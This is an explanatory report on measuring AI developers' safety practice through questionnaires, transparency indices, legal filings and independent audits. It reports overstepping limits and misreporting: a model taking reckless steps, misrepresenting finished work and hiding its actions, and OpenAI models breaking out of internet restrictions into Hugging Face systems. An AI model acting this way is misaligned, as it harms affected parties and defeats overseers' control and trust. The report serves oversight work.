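# Measuring AI developers' safety practice with surveys and independently verified self-reports

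## What counts as safety practice at an AI developer

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models. A few developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable models, called frontier models. Safety practice is what a developer regularly does to find, reduce and respond to risks from its AI systems. This includes who tests a new model, when they test it, and who can delay or block its release.

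Nearly all safety practice at an AI developer happens out of public view. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. During that time, a model may be generating training data, running evaluations and maintaining the company's infrastructure, all of which *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts as privileged work. Anyone who wants to know how carefully a company handles this period has to rely on people with reasons to give a biased answer. One way to find out is to have the developer report on itself and an independent body check the report. Another is to survey the company's employees and outsiders who watch it closely.

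### Policy, practice, effectiveness and outcome

People who argue about whether a company "takes safety seriously" often mean different things. Some mean its written policy, while others mean what its staff do, whether those practices work, or whether anyone has been harmed. For example, a company might have a rule that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, before its staff use the model widely.

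A safety rule can exist as a written policy. Twelve companies have published such policies, usually called safety frameworks, since pledging to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) now requires large frontier developers to have one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework must set out the company's risk assessments and mitigations before it releases a frontier model or uses one extensively inside the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%, partly because companies wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" instead of making firm promises. A company can hardly break a promise to test models "as appropriate",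 so nobody can show that it did.

Safety practice is what a developer actually does when a model is ready and its engineers want to use it. It includes whether tests finish before access opens, whether a slightly retrained version counts as a new model, and who can waive the testing requirement and how often they do. Practice can differ from published policy. Stelling and colleagues point to xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (the usual public summary of a model's tests) although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Other companies may do more than they publish.

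Anthropic gives an unusually full account of a practice like the one in the example in its system card (a long report on tests and known problems) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it shared with a limited group in 2026. With earlier models, staff could start work as soon as the company judged a version ready from tests run during training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour window in which only a small testing group could use the model in tools that let it act on its own. A team from several departments ran about a dozen sets of checks, and research leadership reviewed the findings before lifting the block. The team looked mainly for misaligned behaviour, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, so the practice is similar to the rule in the example but not quite the same.

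Effectiveness is whether the practice does its job. In the same case, the team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Over the following period, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, in which it took reckless steps to finish a task. Anthropic writes that it had not been aware of this level of risk when it first let staff use those versions. The trouble arose in long working sessions on networked computers, which its automated tests had difficulty imitating. Staff had followed the procedure, but it missed something important. The checks did pick up a tendency to misrepresent finished work, and Anthropic itself regarded the window as a coarse check for the most acute dangers. However, all of this comes from the company's own document, and a less forthcoming developer could have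 had the same experience without anyone outside hearing of it.

Part of the difficulty is that some bad behaviour is too rare to find reliably by random sampling. Anthropic's monitoring found clear attempts by the model to hide what it had done in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding tool. Testers who sampled 100,000 ordinary sessions at random would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing a single case. Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour improve those odds only if the testers correctly guess what provokes it.

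The outcome is whether harm occurs. Anthropic judged the risk from its incidents manageable. A worse case followed at OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models got around their internet restrictions during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The example rule requires testing, so a company could comply fully and still have such an accident.

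### Why a clean record proves little

Catastrophic accidents are too rare for a count of them to show how careful a developer is, so a measure of safety practice also has to cover policies and procedures. In a hypothetical example, a careful developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. The careful developer has a 97% chance of going three years without a catastrophic accident, and the careless one has an 86% chance. An observer who initially considered a company equally likely to be either should, after three years without one, put the probability that it is the careful developer at about 53%, barely above the initial 50%.

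Waiting for a longer accident record doesn't help much either. It would take about 300 company-years without an accident to be 95% confident that a company's yearly chance of one is below 1%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies twice a year, covers nine developers. Together, those nine would need about 33 years to reach that total, and their models would be very different long before then.

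Accidents depend on how people use models as well as on care. Anthropic argues that as models grow more capable, people give them harder work and watch them less closely, and that this can outweigh added caution. A developer could therefore improve its practice every year and still see its incidents get worse.

Near-misses are more common than disasters and so provide more information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and other safety-critical industries for the lesson that near-misses often come before a real failure. But a company that monitors its models closely will record more near-misses than one that does not, so ranking developers by their incident counts could punish the most attentive ones.

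### What outsiders can see

Policy is the easiest of the four for outsiders to see, because companies publish it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. Developers submit those summaries confidentially, according to the bill description at Plural Policy, a service that tracks legislation. The public can therefore read a company's rule on testing before wide use, while the state receives a summary of what the company concluded about the risk.

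Independent testing has filled little of this gap. Charnock and colleagues observe that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. Such tests can reveal a great deal about a model, but almost nothing about which employees had already been using it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether developers assess the systems they use internally as systematically as those they release. In response to the Future of Life Institute's company questionnaire, one developer said external safety tests had finished before broad internal use, and another said they had finished after it.

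Scores based on published documents have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate a company with strong safety practices but little documentation, and overrate one with detailed commitments but poor follow-through. They add that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent auditing.

### Asking the developer, asking everyone else

A self-report is a developer's own statement about its practices, whether in a questionnaire, a published report or a legal filing. The developer is best placed to describe those practices because it holds the test results, the access records and the emails in which somebody asked for an exception, but it also gains by looking good to customers, regulators and recruits. Brundage and colleagues write of companies "checking their own homework" and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their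 tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Such pressure can make a report misleading even when its writer is sincere, because it can affect the testing and approvals that the report describes.

The remedy is verification, in which an independent body tests a claim against evidence that the developer does not fully control. Suppose a developer states that it tested each of its last five models before wide internal use. A verifier could compare when each set of tests ended with when staff accounts gained access, and could interview engineers who used the models early. Assurance levels are based on the idea that trust in the result should depend on what the verifier got to see. The verified-report track consists of self-reports and the independent findings on them. It is weakest where the developer has chosen to claim nothing, because a verifier who only checks claims will not examine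 the practices that the developer left out.

The survey track consists of structured answers from staff and outsiders about a developer's practice. Staff can notice things that are missing from filings, for instance that half the people in the building had the new model a week before the tests were done. But each employee sees only part of the practice, so an engineer on a product team knows when her access began but may not know what the testers found. Staff surveys can also pick up safety climate, the shared sense of how much priority safety really gets at work, which access logs don't record.

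Staff may also be afraid to answer. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars people from speaking ill of the company. According to a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing AI risks from retaliation when they report safety concerns internally or to regulators. A product engineer who fills in a researcher's questionnaire does not clearly meet either the job requirement or the reporting requirement. Many employees also own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to describe it favourably.

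Outsiders such as academics, independent evaluators and specialist journalists can speak more freely and can compare companies. But they see less, and companies choose much of what they see. Evaluators' freedom to speak is also limited because they depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, as Brundage and colleagues note.

### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Stelling and colleagues scored the explicit commitments in developers' frameworks, giving Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, an independent scoring project, gave Google DeepMind 20% but Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what was scored, since other assessments also counted things like safety research and model cards. Both sets of scores may be valid for their own purposes. But the framework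 score is not a valid measure of whether Meta's staff wait for test results, because the scorers examined only the document.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when raters, samples or occasions change. For example, two raters might read the same vague sentence about testing before internal use, and one might mark it "partially addressed", worth 25% on the scale that Stelling and colleagues use, while the other marks it "moderately addressed", worth 50%. Stelling and colleagues concede that the boundary is not always sharp, so they had several researchers review the scores. The 65 criteria do not count equally, but if they did, one such disagreement would shift a company's total by about 0.4 percentage points, and three would be enough to swap the positions of Meta and Google DeepMind.

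High reliability does not guarantee validity. Ten raters could agree perfectly that a framework contains the testing rule while the staff ignore it.

### Who would use the measure

A regulator mostly needs to know whether a company kept a specific promise, not how it ranks in its industry. Under SB 53, a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A finding that could lead to a fine has to hold up if the company's lawyers challenge it.

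To set prices, insurers need standardised figures that they can compare between developers and over time. They can accept a coarse measure if it is consistent. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI harms from coverage altogether because they understand the risks so poorly. Business customers also compare developers, but many only want to know whether a supplier meets some minimum standard, and most lack the expertise to check this themselves.

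A company's board oversees one company and needs to know its faults in detail. Directors couldn't learn from a ranking of second among nine companies who let staff use the last model before testing had finished. Brundage and colleagues would give boards and executives the full, unredacted audit report and the public a summary. An employee who has seen her own team skip a test would also want to know whether that was an isolated case or the company's usual practice.

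It is hard to serve all of these people with one instrument. Ranking developers requires asking them all the same questions, in the same words each year. Finding one company's faults requires investigating its particular systems, with questions that would make no sense at other companies. A public ranking gives outsiders something to act on, but it also gives developers and their staff a stronger motive to flatter the company. A confidential review may draw franker answers but leave the public uninformed. For the testing rule, a ranking might compare the share of each developer's models that finished their tests before wide internal use. A board would want the names of the models that did not, and of the people who approved the exceptions.

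## What developers report about themselves

Self-reports range from voluntary questionnaires to legal filings, and they differ in how much they cover and in what a company risks by answering badly.

### The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute asks the most detailed questions about safety practice and uses the answers as evidence for its AI Safety Index. It emailed its latest questionnaire to nine companies on 20 April 2026 and published the replies in July. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and it was the first time xAI had not answered since the index began. The previous edition, published in December 2025, also had five participating companies (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The July edition was still the latest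 in early October 2026.

Sixteen of the questions, nearly half, concern whistleblowing. The institute asks whether the company's policy is public, which concerns it covers, whether it protects former employees and how quickly the company must acknowledge a report. These questions are good for assessing the policy, but the institute does not ask how many staff made a report last year, how many reports led to an investigation or how long the investigations took. A company could therefore give perfect answers even if its staff were all afraid to use the policy.

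Google DeepMind and Z.ai replied that nothing had changed since the previous year and skipped the rest of the whistleblowing questions. Meta said its policy is not public, apart from a summary in its code of conduct, and that it "is developing further protocols" for reporting breaches of its safety framework. Another developer wrote that its agreements with staff contain no non-disparagement clauses, except where the company and an employee have signed a mutual one. It didn't say how many employees have signed one.

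The six questions on external testing drew more informative answers. Four of the five companies said they had commissioned independent organisations to test their latest model before release. The Future of Life Institute defined "independent" as having no financial or governance ties to the developer, and in 2026 it began asking about those ties for each tester. OpenAI named three testers with no financial ties to it: the American and British governments' AI testing institutes and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But OpenAI also said METR had chosen not to evaluate the latest model, GPT-5.5, directly, so by its account only the two government institutes tested GPT-5.5 without a financial tie. Google DeepMind said it pays its testers but that payment never depends on their conclusions. Meta's testers included Scale AI, a data company in which Meta had bought a large stake the year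 before.

The institute also asked what outside testers may publish. OpenAI ticked five options, including one stating that testers may publish without the company's approval once the model is released. OpenAI explained in a note that this applies only to tests run on the released model, and that a confidentiality agreement covers earlier results. Counting only the ticks would therefore make OpenAI seem more open than it claims to be.

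Only three questions deal with internal deployment, the period that outsiders can see least. Five of nine companies took part, but the published appendix shows answers to each of these questions from only two. The institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

The last nine questions cover safety teams, emergency plans, safety frameworks and a few technical matters. Some are specific enough to be useful whatever the company's writing style. For example, a company can tick a box to say that it successfully tested rolling back a deployed model, including its internal deployments, within the last twelve months. One developer ticked every box about emergencies, including that one, but gave no dates or documents. Anthropic ticked none of them and linked to three of its publications. To compare the two companies, a reader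 has to search Anthropic's documents for the answers and trust the other company's answers without supporting evidence.

Some companies give unflattering answers about their own practices. One admitted that it has no written policy of notifying any outside authority when a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI reported that it had not trained GPT-5.5 on dangerous tasks to find out how capable it could become at them, and argued that this test matters mainly for models whose weights a company releases. Such admissions are probably more reliable than favorable claims, because a company has little to gain by inventing them. But the Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful".

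### Transparency reports

Other voluntary reports cover more companies but fewer details of safety practice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is about whether the company discloses a particular piece of information about a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others build products). Most of the indicators cover topics such as training data, computing power and usage. A few bear directly on safety practice, such as whether the developer names the outside organisations that tested the model before release, and whether some body reviews the model before deployment.

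Stanford CRFM asked 23 companies for reports for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Seven (30%) agreed, down from 74% the year before. Stanford CRFM compiled reports on another six companies itself from public documents. The average score also fell, from 58 to 41.

That 17-point drop partly reflects growing secrecy and partly reflects changes to the index. Wan and colleagues found companies withholding facts they had previously disclosed, such as how much computing power AI21 Labs used for training. But Wan and colleagues had also rewritten the index, keeping only nine of the 100 indicators the same and making 55 completely new. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for saying only that its model was capable of "text generation", while the new rules require a list of the capabilities it specifically trained for. Separating the two effects would require scoring the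 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators.

The scoring was fairly reliable. Two team members independently scored each of 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies then had a chance to respond, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average. Companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues attribute largely to effort. The index is a reasonable measure of how much companies disclose, but a company would earn the same point for a detailed answer even if it were false.

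In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, under the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* turns the code's 11 actions into structured questions on topics such as risk management, governance and safety research. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. Nineteen organisations appeared in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, counted 25 by 4 May 2026 in its *Hiroshima AI Process*. Later that month the OECD (2026) launched a shorter version aimed partly at small businesses, and announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it.

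The Hiroshima framework is open to companies that use or supply AI as well as those that train it. Its questions must make sense for all of them, so they are poorly suited to finding out who had access to an unreleased frontier model in a particular week. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports annually but does not vouch for them. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD emphasises that listing a participant is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

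### Reports that the law requires

Unlike with a questionnaire, a company can't simply decline to make a legal filing, and lying in the filing can cost it money. The main laws are California's SB 53, the European Union's AI Act, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Companies can also sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

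| Law | Main safety reports | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, a transparency report with each new frontier model, and summaries of risk assessments of internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework and related disclosures | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
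| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Safety framework and a report on each of the most capable models, sent to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California prohibits developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The prohibition is not limited to official filings, so it might cover a developer's answers to a researcher's questionnaire, although it is unclear whether a court would read it that way. The law exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The EU can penalize a company for giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete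 or misleading information in response to a request. Because the rule covers incomplete information, the Commission can punish a company for leaving something out.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53 counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. The EU could fine the same company €15 million or more. But the size of a fine matters little if nobody checks the statement, and a company can reduce its legal risk by being vaguer, without becoming any more honest. A penalty for false statements gives its lawyers a reason to prefer "we take a risk-based approach to internal testing", which almost certainly couldn't be proved false, to "we tested every model before staff used it", which could.

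### Five faults

A self-report can mislead by being vague, selective, out of date or false, or by leaving out a topic entirely. Developers' 2026 answers to the Future of Life Institute include examples of most of these problems.

Vagueness is the most common fault. Google DeepMind's policy says that if a model poses a serious public danger, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this will help to make frontier AI safe. Like a promise to test models "as appropriate", this policy is almost impossible to break, because a company that told no government could say that sharing would not have helped.

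A report can also be accurate but selective, sometimes partly because of how the question is worded. The institute asks for the highest level of access that any external evaluator received, and for the longest period that any evaluator had. A developer that gave one evaluator full access for three weeks and five others restricted access for three days could truthfully report only the first arrangement. The institute could fix this by also asking for the shortest period, or for a list of all the evaluators with their dates.

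Self-reports about AI go out of date unusually quickly. The institute's form listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the current frontier models, but OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 and Anthropic referred to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. In June, before the institute had published the answers, Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5. An annual report on a company that releases several models a year will usually describe the testing of a model the company has already replaced. Answers of "no changes since last year" make this worse, because the reader has to find the old answer and trust that it was right.

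False answers are harder to illustrate, because nobody outside the companies has the records needed to detect them. The nearest example is an answer that the company itself corrected. The institute asked whether the released model was the same version that had gone through the final safety evaluations. Google DeepMind ticked the option saying that it had modified the model further and described all the changes in the model's documentation. In its comment, however, it wrote that the model card summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention the changes, which it called very minor. It justified the tick by pointing to its fuller report on Gemini 3.0 Pro, an earlier model that it considers its last new flagship. The comment was candid, but a researcher who recorded only the ticks would have recorded a false answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

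Finally, companies leave information out. When the institute asked how many technical staff were on each safety team, only one answer included a figure, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. Two companies described their safety frameworks as "substantially implemented". The institute asked companies choosing this option to state which parts were missing and when they would be ready, but neither did. Readers therefore know that part of each framework is missing, but not whether it is a minor reporting rule or the protection against theft of the model.

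### Companies that do not answer at all

The four companies that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 also have the four lowest overall grades. Not answering can itself lower a grade, because the institute's expert graders consider whether a company answered and have less evidence of what it does well if it didn't. The low grades are therefore limited evidence that companies that refuse to answer have something to hide.

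A developer's failure to answer a survey does not by itself show bad practice, because the same developer may answer one survey and not another. Anthropic answered the institute's questionnaire but sent no report to the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025, although it had sent one the year before. According to Stanford CRFM, it still scored second among the six companies that the index has covered in every edition, ahead of Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all sent reports. Z.ai also answered the institute's questionnaire but, under its former name, Zhipu AI, never replied to the index's team.

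Companies gave Wan and colleagues fairly ordinary reasons for declining. One did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. These could be excuses, but a careful company with cautious lawyers might give the same reasons as a careless one.

A company's failure to answer a questionnaire is evidence of carelessness only if careless companies answer less often than careful ones. Suppose 80% of careful developers answer and 50% of careless ones do. If a company initially seemed equally likely to be either, its failure to answer would raise the probability that it is careless to about 71%. If both kinds answered 60% of the time, the probability would stay at 50%. Nobody knows the real rates, and nine companies are probably too few to estimate them. It is therefore sensible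 to record missing answers as missing, publish the response rate for each question and fill the gaps from other evidence where possible. A separate score for openness can still penalise silence, since a company that won't answer is less transparent by definition.

### Inflated reports in nursing homes

No study has compared a large set of AI developers' self-reports with their internal records, so the best evidence on how inaccurate unchecked reports are comes from other industries. American nursing homes are a particularly clear case. For years Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, rated nursing homes partly on the staffing levels they reported for the two weeks before their annual inspection. Nobody systematically verified these figures. The government then began to require daily staffing figures based on payroll records, which made it possible to compare the two methods across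 almost the whole industry.

Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News reported in *"It's Almost Like a Ghost Town." Most Nursing Homes Overstated Staffing for Years* (2018) that seven in ten of more than 14,000 nursing homes had lower staffing under the payroll method, with an average decrease of 12%. The old figures had counted toward public star ratings that families used to choose a home, so the homes had an obvious reason to report high numbers.

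False reporting doesn't explain all of the difference. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski analysed the payroll data in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (2019) and found that staffing rose before and during inspections and fell afterwards. A home could therefore report its staffing accurately for those two weeks and still give a misleading picture of the year. Payroll records are also imperfect because they miss unpaid overtime. The comparison shows a large gap between the two methods, but not how much of it comes from false reports, temporary increases in staffing or differences in counting.

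The 12% figure shouldn't be applied to AI companies. Hours worked are much easier to measure than the quality of a safety test, and an AI developer can answer vaguely where a nursing home has to report a number. That probably leaves developers more room to exaggerate, though they also face more scrutiny from journalists and rivals than a typical nursing home does. The timing problem does apply to AI companies, because a developer that knows it will have to describe its next major launch may take special care with that launch and less care with the models it uses internally between launches.

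### Turning a vague answer into a checkable claim

A checkable claim is a self-report specific enough that named evidence could show it to be false. The Future of Life Institute asked developers what level of safety testing they require before broad internal deployment, and offered four answers ranging from no formal requirements to the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI chose "other". It wrote that models with strong hacking abilities make it important "to mature our internal deployment posture" and that it was accelerating its work on evaluations, safeguards and procedures. It also said that it monitors all "standard" deployments of its internal coding agents (AI models that write and run code with some independence). This claim is fairly specific, because an investigator could ask which deployments are not standard. But OpenAI did not say whether a model has to pass any test before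 most staff can use it.

Here is how a developer could answer that question in a checkable way. All the details are hypothetical and none of them describe OpenAI.

Replacing the statement about effort with one about practice, such as "We test our models before broad internal use," would at least answer the question. However, a company could defend that statement even if it had tested only one model for one risk, a few hours before everyone got access.

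The developer therefore has to say which models the claim covers, which tests they go through and how many users count as broad internal use. It might write: "We test every new frontier model, and every retrained version that scores higher on our hacking evaluations, for hacking ability and for attempts to deceive its users. We finish these tests before more than 100 employees have access." The claim mentions retrained versions because a developer could otherwise test one version and then give staff a more capable one.

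Next, the developer adds a period, such as "between 1 January and 30 June 2026", because "we test" could describe last week or an intention for next year. A fixed period also lets the developer give numbers: "Seven models met this description. Six completed the tests first, and one did not." Admitting the exception makes the claim more believable and shows readers which case to look into.

A specific claim also makes individuals answerable for it. If the developer writes that "the head of safety testing approved access for the six models, and the chief scientist approved the exception on 12 March", those two people know that their names are attached to the statement. It is harder for a person to sign a specific statement about her own decisions than for a communications team to publish a general one about the company's values.

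The last step is to name the evidence, which here would be the dated test reports, the log of staff accounts with access to each model and the record of the exception. The complete claim now reads:

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2026, seven models met our definition of a new or more capable frontier model. For six of them, we finished our tests for hacking ability and deception before more than 100 employees had access, and the head of safety testing approved that access. The chief scientist approved an exception for the seventh on 12 March. The test reports, access logs and exception record show the dates.

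A single log entry could disprove this claim. For example, the claim is false if the 101st employee gained access to one of the six models on 3 May and the test report is dated 5 May.

A checkable claim can still be unhelpful. The developer chose the limit of 100 employees, and it could let 99 people use an untested model for months without making the claim false. It also chose the tests, which might be poor ones. If an outside body set the definitions for every developer, developers would have less of this freedom and their answers would be comparable. They would also have less incentive to stay vague while their competitors do, because all of them would have to answer in the same terms.

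## What it means to verify a developer's report

A specific claim can still be false. Checking one properly takes several steps, and their order matters.

### From claim to finding

Suppose a developer claims, as in the earlier example, that it finished safety tests on six of its seven new models before more than 100 employees had access to them, and that the seventh was an approved exception.

The verifier first defines the claim and how to judge it. If a developer reports that testing was "finished", that could mean that the last test had run, that somebody had read the results or that the head of testing had signed the report, and these events could be several days apart. The verifier should settle the meaning before seeing any dates, because afterwards both sides will know which definition gives a favorable result. Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing pre-registration from science,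 where investigators write down their questions, measures and criteria before they know the results.

Next, the verifier lists the evidence that would exist if the claim were true. Testing a large model uses a lot of computing time, so there should be job records as well as a report. Staff accounts should have gained permission on particular dates, and whoever approved the access should have received the results beforehand. A false claim would also leave evidence, such as a request for technical help from the model's 150th user a week before the tests ended. The verifier should write this list before asking the developer for anything. Otherwise, the developer's choice of documents will determine what the verifier checks.

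The verifier then obtains the evidence. The company could email a spreadsheet, but it has less room to edit the data if the verifier extracts it directly or watches an engineer do so. Developers have fair reasons to restrict access. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. It suggests logging every file that reviewers open and having them read sensitive documents in a dedicated room. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, which is called drawing an adverse inference.

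Testing the evidence is simple in this case, because the verifier mainly has to compare dates. The verifier can also follow one model through the whole process with the people who handled it, which Homewood and colleagues call a walkthrough. A walkthrough might show, for instance, that teams share logins, which would make the number of accounts a poor guide to the number of users.

The verifier records every exception, with the model, the date and the person who approved it. It also has to distinguish breaches from gaps in the evidence. A missing log doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule, but counting it as a pass would reward companies for deleting logs. The verifier should therefore be able to report that it could not determine whether the company followed the rule.

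The developer gets a chance to correct factual errors before publication. Suppose the access log shows the 101st employee gaining access at 6 p.m. on 3 May, while the test system shows the tests finishing at 12.30 a.m. on 4 May, so the verifier drafts a finding of a breach. The developer then points out that the access log uses California time and the test system uses Coordinated Universal Time, which is seven hours ahead in May. The tests therefore finished at 5.30 p.m. on 3 May in California, half an hour before the employee gained access, and the verifier should withdraw the finding. If the developer argues instead that the delay was too short to matter, it is disputing the conclusion, and the verifier should record the objection without changing the result. Brundage and colleagues propose documenting the company's responses so that readers can see what it objected to and how the auditor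 replied.

Finally, the verifier publishes a finding together with its scope. A hypothetical one might read:

> We compared test records and access logs for all seven models the developer listed for January to June 2026. The records support the claim for five. They contradict it for one, which 140 employees could use two days before its tests ended. The developer had already reported the seventh as an exception. We did not check whether the list was complete or whether the tests were good.

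Findings about current practice can go out of date as quickly as self-reports, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to expire when they change.

### Which evidence is hardest to fake

A further assurance from the company is the easiest evidence to fake. When a manager signs a statement that something is true, auditors call it a written representation. The signature may discourage lying, but the information comes from the same source as the original claim.

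Documents are somewhat harder to fake, particularly if staff wrote them before they knew that anyone would check. One person can backdate a test report in a few minutes, but producing a false report that fits the board minutes, the approval emails and the next month's plans takes much more work. Even genuine documents can mislead, because they often describe how a process should run rather than how it does run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that reviews of safety documentation have limited ability to show how a system performs under stress.

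A company can fake interviews only if several people tell the same false story, including people it didn't expect the verifier to choose. The verifier should pick the interviewees, see them separately and ask about specific events. "When did you first use this model, and for what?" is a better question than "Did your team follow the rule?" However, interviews are more prone to honest mistakes than documents, since few engineers remember the exact day they received a login. Some employees may also stay quiet because they fear retaliation or, as Homewood and colleagues add, because they expect nothing to change.

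System records, such as access logs, are even harder to falsify because one event often leaves traces in several places. An engineer who changes the date in an access log would also have to change the model's usage records and perhaps the computing bill. But the developer runs all of these systems, and an administrator with enough time and permission could alter them together. Tamper-evident logs make this harder because they reveal later changes.

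Repeating the test is usually the hardest check to fake. If a developer reports that its model solved 12% of a set of hacking problems, an outsider can run the model on the same problems and count how many it solves. The developer could still cheat by supplying a weaker version of the model, so the verifier has to confirm that it has the version the developer tested. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication may also require the exact prompts and scoring rules, and that models vary from one run to the next. Because of this variation, a second result of 14% would not show that the first was dishonest.

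Repeating a test today cannot show that the developer ran it before 3 May. For a claim about timing, system records are better evidence than replication, even if they are easier to fake. The verifier also needs to know where each piece of evidence came from, because a test report, a slide and a board paper that all copied their date from one spreadsheet provide only one piece of evidence about the date.

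### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in what the auditor can access and what the auditor must take on trust. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
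| AAL-2, moderate | Months. A partial view of models' inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Sloppiness, departures from policy in the areas examined, cherry-picked test results | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
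| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found an evasion technique unknown to the system's designers | Several million dollars a year |

The assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

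The biggest difference for safety practice is between the bottom two levels. An AAL-1 auditor might spend three weeks querying a model and report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an audit at this level cannot detect gaps between a company's documents and what its staff do. An AAL-2 auditor has the decision records and interviews needed to confirm that staff followed the required checks before a particular release. Verifying the claim about testing before wide access therefore requires something close to AAL-2.

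At AAL-3, auditors can start to look for models that the company never mentioned. One method, compute accounting, tracks how the company uses its computing power. In a simplified example, if declared projects account for 97% of the computing power available over a year, a hidden training run can have used at most 3%. That would rule out a secret model as large as the flagship, but perhaps not a small modification that removes a model's safeguards. AAL-4 is meant for situations where even a company determined to cheat must be unable to, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty.

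In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for the time being. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A company could meet AAL-1 without anyone checking most of its day-to-day safety practice.

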